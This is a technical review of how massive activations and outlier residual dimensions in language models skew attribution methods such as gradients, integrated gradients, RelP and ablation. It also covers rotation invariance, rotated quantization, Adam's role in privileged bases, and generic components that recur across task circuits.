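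At the first token of LLaMA2-7B, the denominator is about 47.6. With the denominator held constant, dimension 2533 scores 55p and dimension 1415 scores −33q. Each score is the dimension's full normalized value times the rate at which it affects the output. RelP therefore credits the pair with its full length of 64, whereas activation times gradient credited it with 0.007.

Nanda had suggested the same fix, freezing the normalization denominator, but warned that it makes sense only if the model doesn't use normalization to compute anything. The model arguably does use it, because normalization lets a massive activation shrink every other coordinate of its token. With the denominator frozen, those coordinates would stay small even without the pair, so RelP misses part of the damage that zero ablation causes.

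Freezing the attention weights can have an even larger effect. RelP then passes credit only through a token's value vector, not through the key that attracts attention. Since the sink's value vector is close to zero in LLaMA2-7B, nearly all the credit that survived RMSNorm could vanish in the attention step. RelP might then give a low score to a massive activation whose main function is to attract attention. But a large constant at the token where the model makes its prediction would keep its credit if it affects the output without passing through attention, as the last-layer outliers in Pythia-12B do.

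RelP has done well in published tests, but those tests provide little evidence about this problem. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons chosen by RelP were enough to account for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's performance on subject–verb agreement. They also report that RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting. Jafari and colleagues measured how well each method's scores correlated with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about two people and an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. But the two prompts in each pair start with the same word, so the first token's massive activations score zero under all the methods they compared.

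### Ten steps along the path

Integrated gradients should work even when the slope is flat. For a single activation a, the exact result is m(a) − m(r), where r is the baseline, so it equals the ablation score. In practice, researchers compute the slope at a limited number of points along the path from r to a. Arora and colleagues use ten, at 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.

For the massive pair in LLaMA2-7B, nearly all of the change happens close to zero, as in the ablation example. The pair already has 99.5% of its final normalized length at the first of these points, 10% of the way along the path.

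To compare the methods, suppose the logit difference is 3 and is proportional to the pair's normalized length, so it falls to 0 without the pair. All scores below use a zero baseline.

| Method | Score for the pair |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.0003 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points from 10% to 100% | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients, 100 points from 1% to 100% | 1.6 |
| Integrated gradients, 1,000 points from 0.1% to 100% | 2.9 |
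| Integrated gradients, 10 points from 0% to 90% | 28.6 |
| RelP | 3.0 |
| Zero ablation | 3.0 |

The score of 28.6 comes from including the baseline, where the slope is about 95 times the average. Whether the code includes that point hardly matters for ordinary components, but here it changes the score by a factor of about 700. Conventions differ, and Arora and colleagues note that one benchmark's version of integrated gradients takes its gradient at the baseline input when run with a single step.

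The choice of unit also matters here. If only dimension 2533 moves and dimension 1415 stays at −1,547, the change is gradual, and ten points are enough to estimate the coordinate's own normalized size to within about 10%. If the token's whole vector shrinks towards zero, RMSNorm undoes the shrinking except extremely close to zero, so even a thousand points would miss nearly all of the change.

These numbers are derived from one published hidden state, an assumed length of 32 for the ordinary coordinates, and an assumed proportional effect on the logit difference. None of the studies discussed here has computed all three scores for a massive activation and compared them with its ablation effect.

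Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) come closest to a measurement in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*. They trained models with 0.1 and 1 billion parameters and compared the size of the gradient before and after it passed back through RMSNorm. The gradient shrank more for tokens with longer vectors, and most at the first token.

This shrinking alone doesn't make an attribution score small, because activation times gradient multiplies the gradient by the same large values that shrank it, and the two effects cancel. The pair's score is tiny because the slope is nearly zero in one particular direction. Chen, Lin and Yao did not measure that slope separately.

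They also found that the gradient arriving at the first token's normalized vector is typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens, which could raise the score. They measured this for the training loss, which covers predictions at all positions. A circuit analysis usually looks at one prediction, so less gradient might build up at the first token.

If the derivation is roughly right, methods that researchers treat as interchangeable can place the same massive activation at opposite ends of a ranking. Activation times gradient can score it thousands of times lower than zero ablation does, and integrated gradients can score it too low or too high depending on where the method samples the gradient. The methods also give different results on ordinary tasks. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), circuits for addition scored 0.14 with activation times gradient and 1.20 with integrated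 gradients.

### Saturated attention

Attention also has flat regions. When only one key changes, its attention weight p is an S-shaped function of its score, with slope p(1 − p). Suppose a head gives 99% of its attention to the sink, so the slope is about 0.01. If replacing the sink's key lowered its score by 8, a linear estimate would predict that the weight falls by 0.08, but it would actually fall by 0.96, to about 0.03.

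Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives among the keys and queries of Pythia-12B, where attribution patching gave low ranks to components with large effects. They fix this by recomputing the softmax with the new key or query, then multiplying the actual change in attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. This works for the attention step, but it doesn't correct for the flat slope of RMSNorm when the component is a massive activation in the residual stream, because RMSNorm comes before the key.

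Attribution patching can also miss a component whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. A small error in either estimate can make the total look close to zero. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the scores.

If researchers use gradients only to make a shortlist, false negatives are more serious than false positives. They can ablate the top components and discard any that don't matter, but they won't test a component that scored near zero. However, if they use zero ablation, a necessary constant will pass the test as easily as a component that tracks the names.

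*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) shows that gradients can also overstate a component's importance for reasons unrelated to massive activations. In small four-layer models trained to sort numbers, the size of the weight gradients had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with the effects of mean ablation. Some early heads had large gradients, but removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points on average. Removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points, which suggests that they can compensate for each other.

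### Credit that has to add up

Integrated gradients and RelP are both designed to conserve credit, so that component scores add up to the quantity the researcher wants to explain. Arora and colleagues prove that RelP does this, provided it halves the gradient in gated MLPs.

With a zero baseline, conservation requires the attributions to sum to the full value of the success metric. In the linear example, that value is 7. The input accounts for 2, so the constant must receive the other 5. If a model has stored biases, some of the total can be assigned to them. The attention and MLP blocks of the Llama models have none, so activations that work like biases must receive that share instead. With a counterfactual baseline, the attributions sum only to the difference in the metric between the two prompts, and a constant can score zero without violating conservation.

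Conservation fixes the total attribution across a layer, but not each component's share. RelP, for example, can assign almost no attribution to a massive activation at the first token.

The measure of success can also create credit for a constant. To trace how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues used RelP with a zero baseline and took the sum of the five highest raw scores as their measure. A neuron that adds 1 to the score of every token raises this sum by 5 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. It would therefore earn credit without affecting the prediction. (Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons from these circuits by hand.)

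A separate experiment on subject–verb agreement used a zero baseline to choose neurons and mean ablation to test the circuits. A constant neuron could be selected for such a circuit and contribute nothing in the test, because mean ablation would have left its value unchanged if it had been excluded. RelP needed relatively few neurons even in this test, so probably not many of them were constant.

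Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, argue that scores can add up exactly to a model's output and still credit the wrong contributions. They study a video classifier built on a state-space model, which reads a sequence by updating a fixed-size memory. The model normalizes its residual stream before the final classification step, so the output depends on the direction of the stream's vector and not on its length. The obvious way to score a contribution is to project it onto the classification weights for the predicted class. These scores add up to the output, but they also credit contributions that only lengthen the vector. The part of the weights that lies along the vector has no influence on the output, yet it amounts to 32 to 44% of the weights' length.

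The team instead averages the gradient along the path from the stream before each block to the stream after it. A single gradient at the end would be too crude, because the median block moves the stream by 23.8% of its length and the first block moves it by 97%.

In LLaMA2-7B, this principle would credit the block that creates the massive activation, because that block completely changes the direction of the first token's vector. A later block that scaled up the values 2,622 and −1,547 by the same proportion would get almost no credit, whereas RelP would credit it for the increase because RelP freezes the denominator. Averaging along the path would have difficulty with the block that creates the activation, because nearly all of the change in direction happens in the first few percent of the path, as with integrated gradients from zero.

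### Random controls that contain the outlier

With any method, researchers need to know how high a score must be to be meaningful. They often compare it with scores for random directions, but *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that large outlier dimensions can make this comparison useless.

The study tested whether certain directions in the residual stream, such as one linked to refusing a request, lie within a three-dimensional subspace linked to moral content. It scored each direction by how much of it falls inside the subspace, with 1 meaning entirely inside, and compared the result with random directions that vary in the same way as the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, dimension 458 alone accounts for 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions point much the same way. The 95th percentile of their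 scores was 0.92, which a real direction could hardly exceed by much. In Llama-3.1-8B, where dimension 788 accounts for 32% of the variance, the 95th percentile was 0.36.

The outliers also made different concepts look alike. In Qwen2.5-7B, the directions for "ethics" and "moral" content had a cosine similarity of 0.90. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that the activations effectively occupy 1.0 dimensions in Qwen and 1.5 in Llama. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, with sink tokens left out of the calculation, raised the estimates to 39 and 89. In OLMo-3-7B, whose largest dimension holds only 1.4% of the variance, the test's conclusion was the same with and without this correction.

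The choice of token also matters. At the token where Llama-3.1-8B determines whether to refuse, the outlier is absent and the correction made little difference. All this evidence comes from one research programme, and Reblitz-Richardson established each problem in only one or two models.

The study tested directions rather than attribution scores, but attribution scores carry the same risk when researchers draw random controls from a model's raw activations. If the controls share the outlier, an ordinary component that matters for the task can look no better than chance. Removal experiments usually use random dimensions as controls. Almost all of these are far smaller than a massive activation, so the massive activation can look important for the task just because it is large.

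## Whether a single residual dimension is a component

A ranking of residual dimensions treats each of the 4,096 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B as a separate part of the network, although the coordinates depend on the choice of axes. For example, a wind blowing northeast at 10 metres per second has northward and eastward parts of about 7 each. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same wind has parts of 10 and 0. We can turn the axes of a transformer's residual stream in the same way without changing any prediction, so the importance of dimension 1415 may depend on the axes as much as on the model.

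### Rotating every matrix at once

A rotation is a square matrix Q with QᵀQ = I. (This definition also includes reflections, which make no difference here.) It keeps every vector's length, because

‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = ‖x‖²

Let n(x) = x / RMS(x) be RMSNorm without its learned gains. A rotation Q doesn't change the length of x, so x and Qx have the same root mean square. Therefore n(Qx) = Q n(x), which means that rotating before normalizing gives the same result as rotating after.

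The gains would spoil this, because each one belongs to a particular axis. But every block multiplies the normalized vector by a weight matrix straight away, so we can multiply the gains into that matrix and leave RMSNorm without any. Call the result A. We then change the network in four places:

- Each token's embedding e becomes Qe.
- Each matrix A that reads from the residual stream becomes AQᵀ.
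- Each matrix W that writes to it becomes QW.
- The final matrix U, which turns the last vector into scores for tokens, becomes UQᵀ.

A block that used to receive x now receives Qx, and it computes

AQᵀ n(Qx) = AQᵀQ n(x) = A n(x)

Everything inside the block is therefore unchanged. The block outputs QF instead of F, so the new sum is Qx + QF = Q(x + F). The same happens at every block, and the final matrix undoes the rotation. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved this for any rotation Q.

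The matrix has to be a rotation. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) points out that normalization doesn't generally commute with other invertible matrices, because stretching a vector changes the length that RMSNorm divides by.

LayerNorm needs one more step, because subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason LayerNorm doesn't allow arbitrary rotations. *SliceGPT* moves the subtraction earlier, into the embeddings and the matrices that write to the stream. The mean is then always zero, so LayerNorm computes the same thing as RMSNorm, and we can rotate the network as before.

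### The same vector on three sets of axes

Take the first token of LLaMA2-7B, with 2,622 in dimension 2533 and −1,547 in dimension 1415. A Hadamard matrix is a rotation whose entries all have the same magnitude, here 1/√4096 = 1/64, with a mixture of plus and minus signs. Each new coordinate is therefore

(±2622 ± 1547) / 64

plus a small contribution from the other 4,094 coordinates. Half of the new coordinates have a magnitude of about 65 and the other half about 17. We could also pick a rotation that points one axis straight along the vector. The table leaves out the ordinary coordinates.

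| | Original axes | Hadamard axes | One axis along the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest magnitude | 2,622 | 65 | 3,044 |
| Coordinates above 100 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest magnitude after RMSNorm | 55 | 1.4 | 64 |
| Length of the vector | 3,044 | 3,044 | 3,044 |

All three networks make the same predictions, but by the definition of Sun, Chen and colleagues, the token has two massive activations in one network, none in another and one in the third.

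Changing the axes changes ablation scores for single dimensions just as much. Setting dimension 2533 to zero at this token turns the token's vector by about 60 degrees. Setting any one dimension to zero on the Hadamard axes turns the vector by at most about 1.2 degrees. A researcher who ablated the rotated model one dimension at a time might never notice that the first token was unusual.

### Quantization with rotated models

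Engineers already use such rotations to remove outliers before rounding a model's numbers. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) applied Hadamard rotations to the LLaMA2 models and then stored weights, activations, and cached keys and values in 4 bits, which allow only 16 levels. The perplexity of LLaMA2-7B rose from 5.47 to 6.10, compared with 83.12 under SmoothQuant, an earlier method that rescales the outlier dimensions. Average accuracy on six tasks fell from 69.82% to 65.64% in LLaMA2-7B and from 77.07% to 75.98% in LLaMA2-70B. These losses come from the rounding, since the rotated 7B model scored 69.65% with 8 bits, almost the same as the original.

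In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured how rotation changes the activations using kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and much higher if a few values are far larger than the rest. It was above 200 in many layers of LLaMA2-7B, and about 3 in all of them after a random rotation. When the model was quantized to 4 bits throughout, its average accuracy on eight tasks was 36.8% without rotation. Accuracy rose to 56.0% with rotations of the residual stream and the value vectors, and to 64.0% with further rotations inside the blocks, compared with 66.9% at full precision.

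The choice of axes matters when a computer rounds each coordinate, so rotations that are equivalent at full precision can differ a lot after rounding. When Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations of LLaMA2-7B at 4 bits, the best scored 13 points higher than the worst, so they train the rotation instead of choosing it at random. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes a chip design for machine translation with 8-bit numbers. The model produced garbage on the original axes and the exact reference translation on rotated ones.

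In the most direct test, which involves no low-bit quantization, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated all the matrices of a 200-million-parameter model (*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*). The model's loss of about 3.02 changed by less than it does between random seeds.

### What a rotation leaves in place

A rotation doesn't change the length of the first token's vector, so RMSNorm still shrinks everything outside the massive pair by the same factor. The rotation can spread that vector's size over more dimensions, but not over other tokens. On the Hadamard axes, the first token is much larger than an ordinary token in every coordinate.

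The direction survives too, under a new description. On the original axes the massive part of the vector points along

u = 0.86 · e₂₅₃₃ − 0.51 · e₁₄₁₅

where eⱼ is the unit vector of dimension j. In the rotated network it points along Qu. The keys and queries come out as before, so the sink attracts the same attention.

Neurons also keep their identity after a rotation. Their weighted sums don't change, because (Qg)·(Qx) = g·x for any weights g. We can't mix neurons with each other as we mix residual dimensions, since the activation function acts on each one separately. For this reason, *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), which rotates models to hide users' inputs, only reorders the neurons. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, neuron 1417 would still write the massive activation after a rotation, but the input that triggers it would no longer be in dimension 894. Attention heads remain whole units, but the coordinates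 of a head's value vectors are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream, and *QuaRot* rotates them too.

### Why the outliers lie on the axes

One argument that the original axes can't be arbitrary is that the outliers lie on them. If training didn't favor any axes, a large feature would point in a random direction and be spread across every coordinate, as the first token's vector is after a Hadamard rotation. Instead, almost all of that vector's length is in two of the 4,096 original coordinates. Researchers call axes that stand out in this way a privileged basis.

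Elhage and colleagues tested possible causes of the outliers one at a time. They replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all dimensions and so treats all axes alike. The outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme. The team also tested whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was the cause, since it might favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. They trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks, and it learned as well as the standard model. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the outliers reappeared when the team measured the same activations along the axes that the blocks' weights used. When each block had its own rotation, only faint outliers appeared, so the blocks seem to produce them together by sharing one set of axes.

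The optimizer was the remaining explanation, though the team didn't claim to have proved it. Adam, on which AdamW is based, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. In the first step, this gives every weight an update of about the same size. If the gradient for two weights is (10, 0.1), plain gradient descent moves almost entirely along the first axis, while Adam moves equally along both, in proportion to (1, 1). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (7.1, 7.0). Adam again moves by (1, 1), which is about (1.4, 0) on the original axes. The direction in which Adam moves the model therefore depends on the axes we use to describe the weights.

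*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam depends on the choice of axes because it squares individual gradients, and that only reordering the axes or flipping their signs makes no difference to it. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that started as the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Each pair diverged at the first Adam step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. These experiments didn't look at residual outliers, but the finding that the order of the axes doesn't matter fits what McClendon and colleagues saw in Pythia-410M, where the largest values were in different dimensions with each random seed. Adam may favour the axes over other directions, but no particular axis.

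### Training with other optimizers

Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran the test that Elhage and colleagues had left undone. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent it stayed near 0, although the model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They consider it settled that Adam causes the privileged basis.

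Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same contrast in a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Its kurtosis was 140 when trained with Adam and between 3 and 5 with gradient descent. They then built OrthoAdam, an optimizer that rotates the gradients with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule to the rotated gradients, and rotates the resulting update back. This keeps Adam's speed, but the axes Adam works in no longer line up with the model's. They combined OrthoAdam with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head's attention weights can sum to less than 1. The table shows kurtosis at the first token and at later tokens.

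| Model (130 million parameters) | First token | Later tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, standard | 514.9 | 141.5 | 22.9 |
| GPT-2, OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
| GPT-2, softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 22.7 |
| GPT-2, both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 22.8 |
| Llama 2, standard | 435.0 | 170.0 | 17.4 |
| Llama 2, OrthoAdam | 435.8 | 169.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama 2, softmax-1 | 208.2 | 181.2 | 17.2 |
| Llama 2, both | 4.2 | 6.9 | 17.3 |

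In GPT-2, changing the optimizer removed most of the outliers at later tokens but hardly affected the first token, where massive activations occur. In the Llama model, changing the optimizer alone had no effect. The Llama results suggest two causes, either of which is enough to produce outliers, although Kaul and colleagues describe the attention sink and the outliers as unrelated. All of these models had a single gain for each normalization. In a shorter experiment, a GPT-2 model with OrthoAdam, softmax-1 and a separate gain for every dimension, as in the released Llama models, had a kurtosis of 380.9. Adam is therefore only one of the reasons why outliers lie on axes.

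Kurtosis also measures only how unevenly a vector's magnitude is spread over the axes, not how large it is. A 350-million-parameter GPT-2 with both changes had a kurtosis of 3.1 at the first token, yet its largest value there still averaged 388, compared with 40,196 in the standard version. A model trained by gradient descent could in principle have a very long first-token vector that isn't aligned with any axis, which would have the same effect on attention but a normal kurtosis. Caples and Neuhaus showed that their second model had no special axes, but not that it had no large constant.

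### The same dimensions in many weight matrices

The special axes are also visible in the weights of released models. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, measured the length of the column or row for each residual dimension in every layer's query, key, value and output matrices. They flagged a dimension if this length was more than four standard deviations above the average. The table gives the number of layers in which they flagged each dimension.

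| Model and dimension | Query | Key | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B (32 layers), 2533 | 32 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 3431 | 25 | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 1512 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| BERT-base (12 layers), 381 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| BERT-base, 308 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The dimensions with large weights overlap with those that have massive activations, but the two sets aren't the same. Dimension 2533 has one of LLaMA2-7B's massive activations, and 308 and 381 are the pair that Kovaleva and colleagues found in BERT. Attention reads 381 with large query and key weights and writes to 308 with large output weights, which might be related to why zeroing them harms different tasks. But 3431 and 1512 have no massive activations, and 1415, the second massive dimension of LLaMA2-7B, isn't among the top dimensions that the team lists.

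Dewage and colleagues suggest that the recurring dimensions are channels through which layers communicate. They didn't test this, since their ablations removed large singular values and large individual weights, not these dimensions. They also measured the matrices without multiplying in the normalization gains, so large query weights could be compensating for a small gain.

### Ranking dimensions and testing directions

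The original axes thus say something about how a model was trained and how badly it will suffer from rounding. They don't settle what its components are. Activation times gradient shows the difficulty clearly. If g is the gradient at vector x, rotation turns the two into Qx and Qg, and the sum of the scores over all dimensions is

(Qx)·(Qg) = x·g

The total stays the same, but each dimension's share depends on Q. If one axis points along x, that dimension has the whole total and every other dimension has zero. The same network therefore has infinitely many possible rankings of its residual dimensions. The size of a circuit also depends on Q. Keeping the massive part of the first token takes two dimensions on the original axes and all 4,096 on the Hadamard axes.

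Results of individual ablations avoid this problem if we state them in terms of directions. Removing the part of x that lies along u gives x − (u·x)u. Doing the same with Qu in the rotated network gives the rotated version of that vector, so every later block computes the same thing and the damage is identical. This also holds if we set the part along u to its average or to its value on a counterfactual prompt. Li's result for Llama-3-8B still holds in the rotated network as a claim about the three-dimensional space that the clamped dimensions span.

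For LLaMA2-7B, one would test whether the first token's vector has a large, nearly constant part along u, and whether the model fails without it. This test works on any axes, even for someone who has only a rotated copy of the model. Treating u as one unit also avoids separately scoring two coordinates that rise and fall together.

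## What it shows when the same component appears in every circuit

Researchers who score directions, neurons or whole blocks may find the same one near the top of the ranking for every task they try. A generic component like this can't be what distinguishes choosing between "Anna" and "Tom" from adding two numbers, but it might still be part of how the model does both. It could hold the same value each time, as a massive activation does, or it could do work that all the tasks need but that differs from prompt to prompt. Several teams have found generic components while tracing circuits, and most set them aside to study the rest.

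### Twelve neurons that are always active

Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, 257 neurons scored high enough to enter the circuit. The team picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. When they suppressed the neurons in the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states, which fits the label.

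Twelve other neurons had no such role. They appeared at many token positions and in the circuits for every dataset the team tried, including addition problems and antonyms in several languages. The team removed all 12 by hand because it judged that neurons that are always active provide no useful information about a task.

Arora and colleagues list the neurons and the reason for removing them, but they did not examine what the neurons add to the residual stream, so they did not show that these neurons write massive activations. Two facts make the connection doubtful. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the closely related LLaMA3 8B creates its massive activation in the MLP of the first layer, whereas the 12 neurons are in 12 different layers, the earliest being layer 2 (counting from 0). Massive activations also occur at very few tokens, while these neurons are active at many. The neurons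 could still contribute to an outlier dimension, which is large at most tokens.

Anyone with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B could check whether the 12 neurons help to maintain its outlier dimensions. They do if their W_down columns point mostly into those dimensions, and they do something else if the columns are spread evenly. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the neuron that writes the massive activation has nearly all of its W_down column's magnitude in a few residual dimensions.

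The scoring method helps explain why these neurons ranked high. The team used RelP with a zero baseline, so a neuron with activation a and gradient g scores a·g. If its activation always lies between 1.9 and 2.1, it scores about 2g on every prompt. With a counterfactual baseline, it would score at most 0.2g and would probably drop out of the circuit without manual removal.

But a neuron can be active on every input without its activation being constant. The token frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied matter because their activations vary with the context, even though this variation is useful for almost any text. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their averages would show whether their variation matters too. The datasets also share a chat template in which the model's reply begins with "Answer:", so some of the neurons might respond to the template and be inactive on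 ordinary text.

### Credit that goes to the first token

In earlier work on circuit tracing, people interpreted the parts of a circuit themselves. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated this step. It describes each neuron partly by an input profile, which divides the neuron's activation among the tokens of the prompt. Each token's share is its embedding multiplied by the gradient of the neuron's activation, computed with RelP.

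To see how far back in the text neurons' dependencies go, one team sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and computed their attribution profiles on web passages. In later layers, most of the attribution went to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The team suspects attention sinks are the reason but didn't test this. They left the BOS token out of all their profiles.

This result is surprising because RelP passes credit through attention only through value vectors, and a sink's value vector is close to zero in LLaMA2-7B. However, a sink also receives far more attention than other tokens. Suppose its value vector is a twentieth as long as an ordinary one and it gets 95% of a head's attention. Its contribution is then 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 times the length of an ordinary value vector, while all the other tokens together contribute at most 0.05. The sink's contribution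 also points the same way every time, while the other tokens' contributions partly cancel. Over many heads and layers, the BOS token could receive a large share of the credit.

Because attribution is conserved, the BOS token is bound to get some of the credit. The part of a neuron's activation that is the same in every text has to be credited to some token, and the BOS token is present in every prompt. The finding therefore fits the view that the BOS token supplies constants. But a profile covers everything at that token, so it doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the massive activation.

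The team left the BOS token out for a practical reason: they group neurons by the cosine similarity of their profiles, and a large entry shared by all profiles makes unrelated neurons look alike. For example, if one neuron has 60% of its profile on the BOS token and 40% on "Dallas", and another has 60% on the BOS token and 40% on "capital", their cosine similarity is 0.69 with the BOS token included and 0 without it.

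Removing the shared entry makes groups easier to tell apart but doesn't ensure they matter. For the Dallas question, the team steered each of 25 groups of neurons in turn, and only one changed the model's top answer.

### First-layer components that score high on every prompt

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) found generic components with a method that uses no gradients. The method runs the model once and fixes the attention weights and neuron activations at their values from that run. It then works backwards from the predicted token to the input, dividing credit for the token among the components that produced it. The paper applied this method to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where earlier research had established a circuit by patching. Components in layer 0 received high credit on every prompt, whether or not it involved the task.

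The team then compared 100 task prompts with matched control prompts that lacked the task. For three known connections in the circuit, they counted how often each component appeared among the components feeding it. Components of the established circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts, and those in layers 7 and 8 appeared about 15 points less often. The strongest components outside the circuit dropped by at most 19 points. In layer 0, neither group changed much. The comparison therefore separates task components from the rest in layers 2 to 6, but not clearly in layers 7 and 8.

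Chen, Plaat and van Stein liken the layer-0 components to a bias term. The components resemble a bias in that they are rated important on every prompt, but their activations may be far from constant. Every token passes through the first layer, so a component that prepares each word for later layers would be rated important on all prompts even though its output for "Anna" differs from its output for "keys". Replacing that output with its average would greatly harm the model's performance, whereas replacing a bias with its average has no effect because a bias is constant.

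*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a universal core of components that behaves differently under zero, mean and resample ablation. Constant activations would produce such a difference, because zero ablation removes them while mean and resample ablation can leave them in place. Any component whose average activation is far from zero could also produce it, so the difference alone doesn't show that the core consists of constants.

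### Six tasks and five models

Michael Li and Nishant Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested generic components most systematically. (Michael Li is a different author from Hengyu Li and Maximilian Li.) They used five models with between two and four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and six tasks:

- Addition of two-digit numbers
- Boolean logic, such as evaluating "true and (false or true)"
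- Indirect object identification
- CopyColors, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every component and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components kept on at least half of its prompts. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and another from individual neurons. For both sets, they scored the components with RelP and with EAP-IG, a version of integrated gradients that moves the model's input from the counterfactual prompt towards the original in five steps.

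They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts for every task. Let Δ(A, B) be the accuracy that task A loses when they ablate task B's circuit. The specificity gap of task A is

Δ(A, A) − the average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks B

If the gap is near zero, ablating another task's circuit harms performance on A about as much as ablating A's own circuit. The table also gives necessity, which is how much more accuracy is lost, as a share, when the circuit is ablated than when the same number and type of random components are. All figures are averages over models and tasks.

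| Components and scoring method | Necessity, zero and mean ablation | Specificity gap, zero and mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56, 0.59 | 0.7, 1.6 points |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 0.11, 0.14 | 5.4, 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49, 0.49 | 29.4, 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50, 0.45 | 26.8, 30.7 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks are hardly specific. RelP's 5.4-point gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. The gaps for the other three models range from −1.0 to 1.1. These RelP circuits also do little more damage than random components, which leaves little room for a gap.

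Circuits of neurons are much more specific to their tasks, and size alone doesn't explain the difference. In Gemma 2 2B with EAP-IG, the circuit for ARC Challenge has about 170 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits average about 2,600, yet ablating it harms ARC Challenge more than ablating the others does. The comparison is less convincing for CopyColors, because its circuit has nearly 6,900 neurons and the others average about 1,200. Indirect object identification is an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit doesn't reduce its accuracy.

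The drawback of this specificity is that a task's neuron circuit covers, on average, only about 4% of the neurons that score high on a single prompt. For heads and blocks, the figure is 89% under EAP-IG and 78% under RelP. The task-specific neurons are therefore mostly not the ones that score high on a given prompt.

### Why blocks appear in so many circuits

Much of the overlap between tasks comes from using components as large as whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of these is 24 components. With EAP-IG, nearly all of the 24 are MLP blocks. If all of them were, any two circuits would share at least 22 blocks, because there are only 26 to choose from. The overlap, meaning the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, would then be at least 22/26, or 85%. Li and Subramani measured averages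 of 83% and 88% for the two Gemma models. Unrelated tasks would produce about the same figures, provided that MLP blocks rank above attention heads.

A block is more likely than a neuron to appear in every circuit because it gets a single score for everything it does. In Llama-3.2-3B, a block contains 8,192 neurons. If addition used 30 of them and the sentence about Anna and Tom used 30 others, the block would be in both circuits. The neuron circuits support this explanation, because they barely overlap for nearly every pair of tasks. The one clear exception is ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, which come from the same benchmark.

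The scoring method also affects which components a circuit contains. EAP-IG and RelP scores for the same prompt have an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks share 23% of their components, by the same measure of overlap. Circuits for two different tasks share 56% if EAP-IG scores both. A circuit's contents therefore depend more on the method than on the task, and a component may appear in every circuit partly because the same method scored them all.

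Li and Subramani also tested whether the parts of a circuit that two tasks don't share are specific to one task. They used stricter circuits, made up of components that ranked in the top 10% on every prompt, and ablated the shared and unshared parts separately. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. For most tasks, ablating the unshared part harmed the other tasks about as much as the task it came from, or more. Ablating the part unique to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

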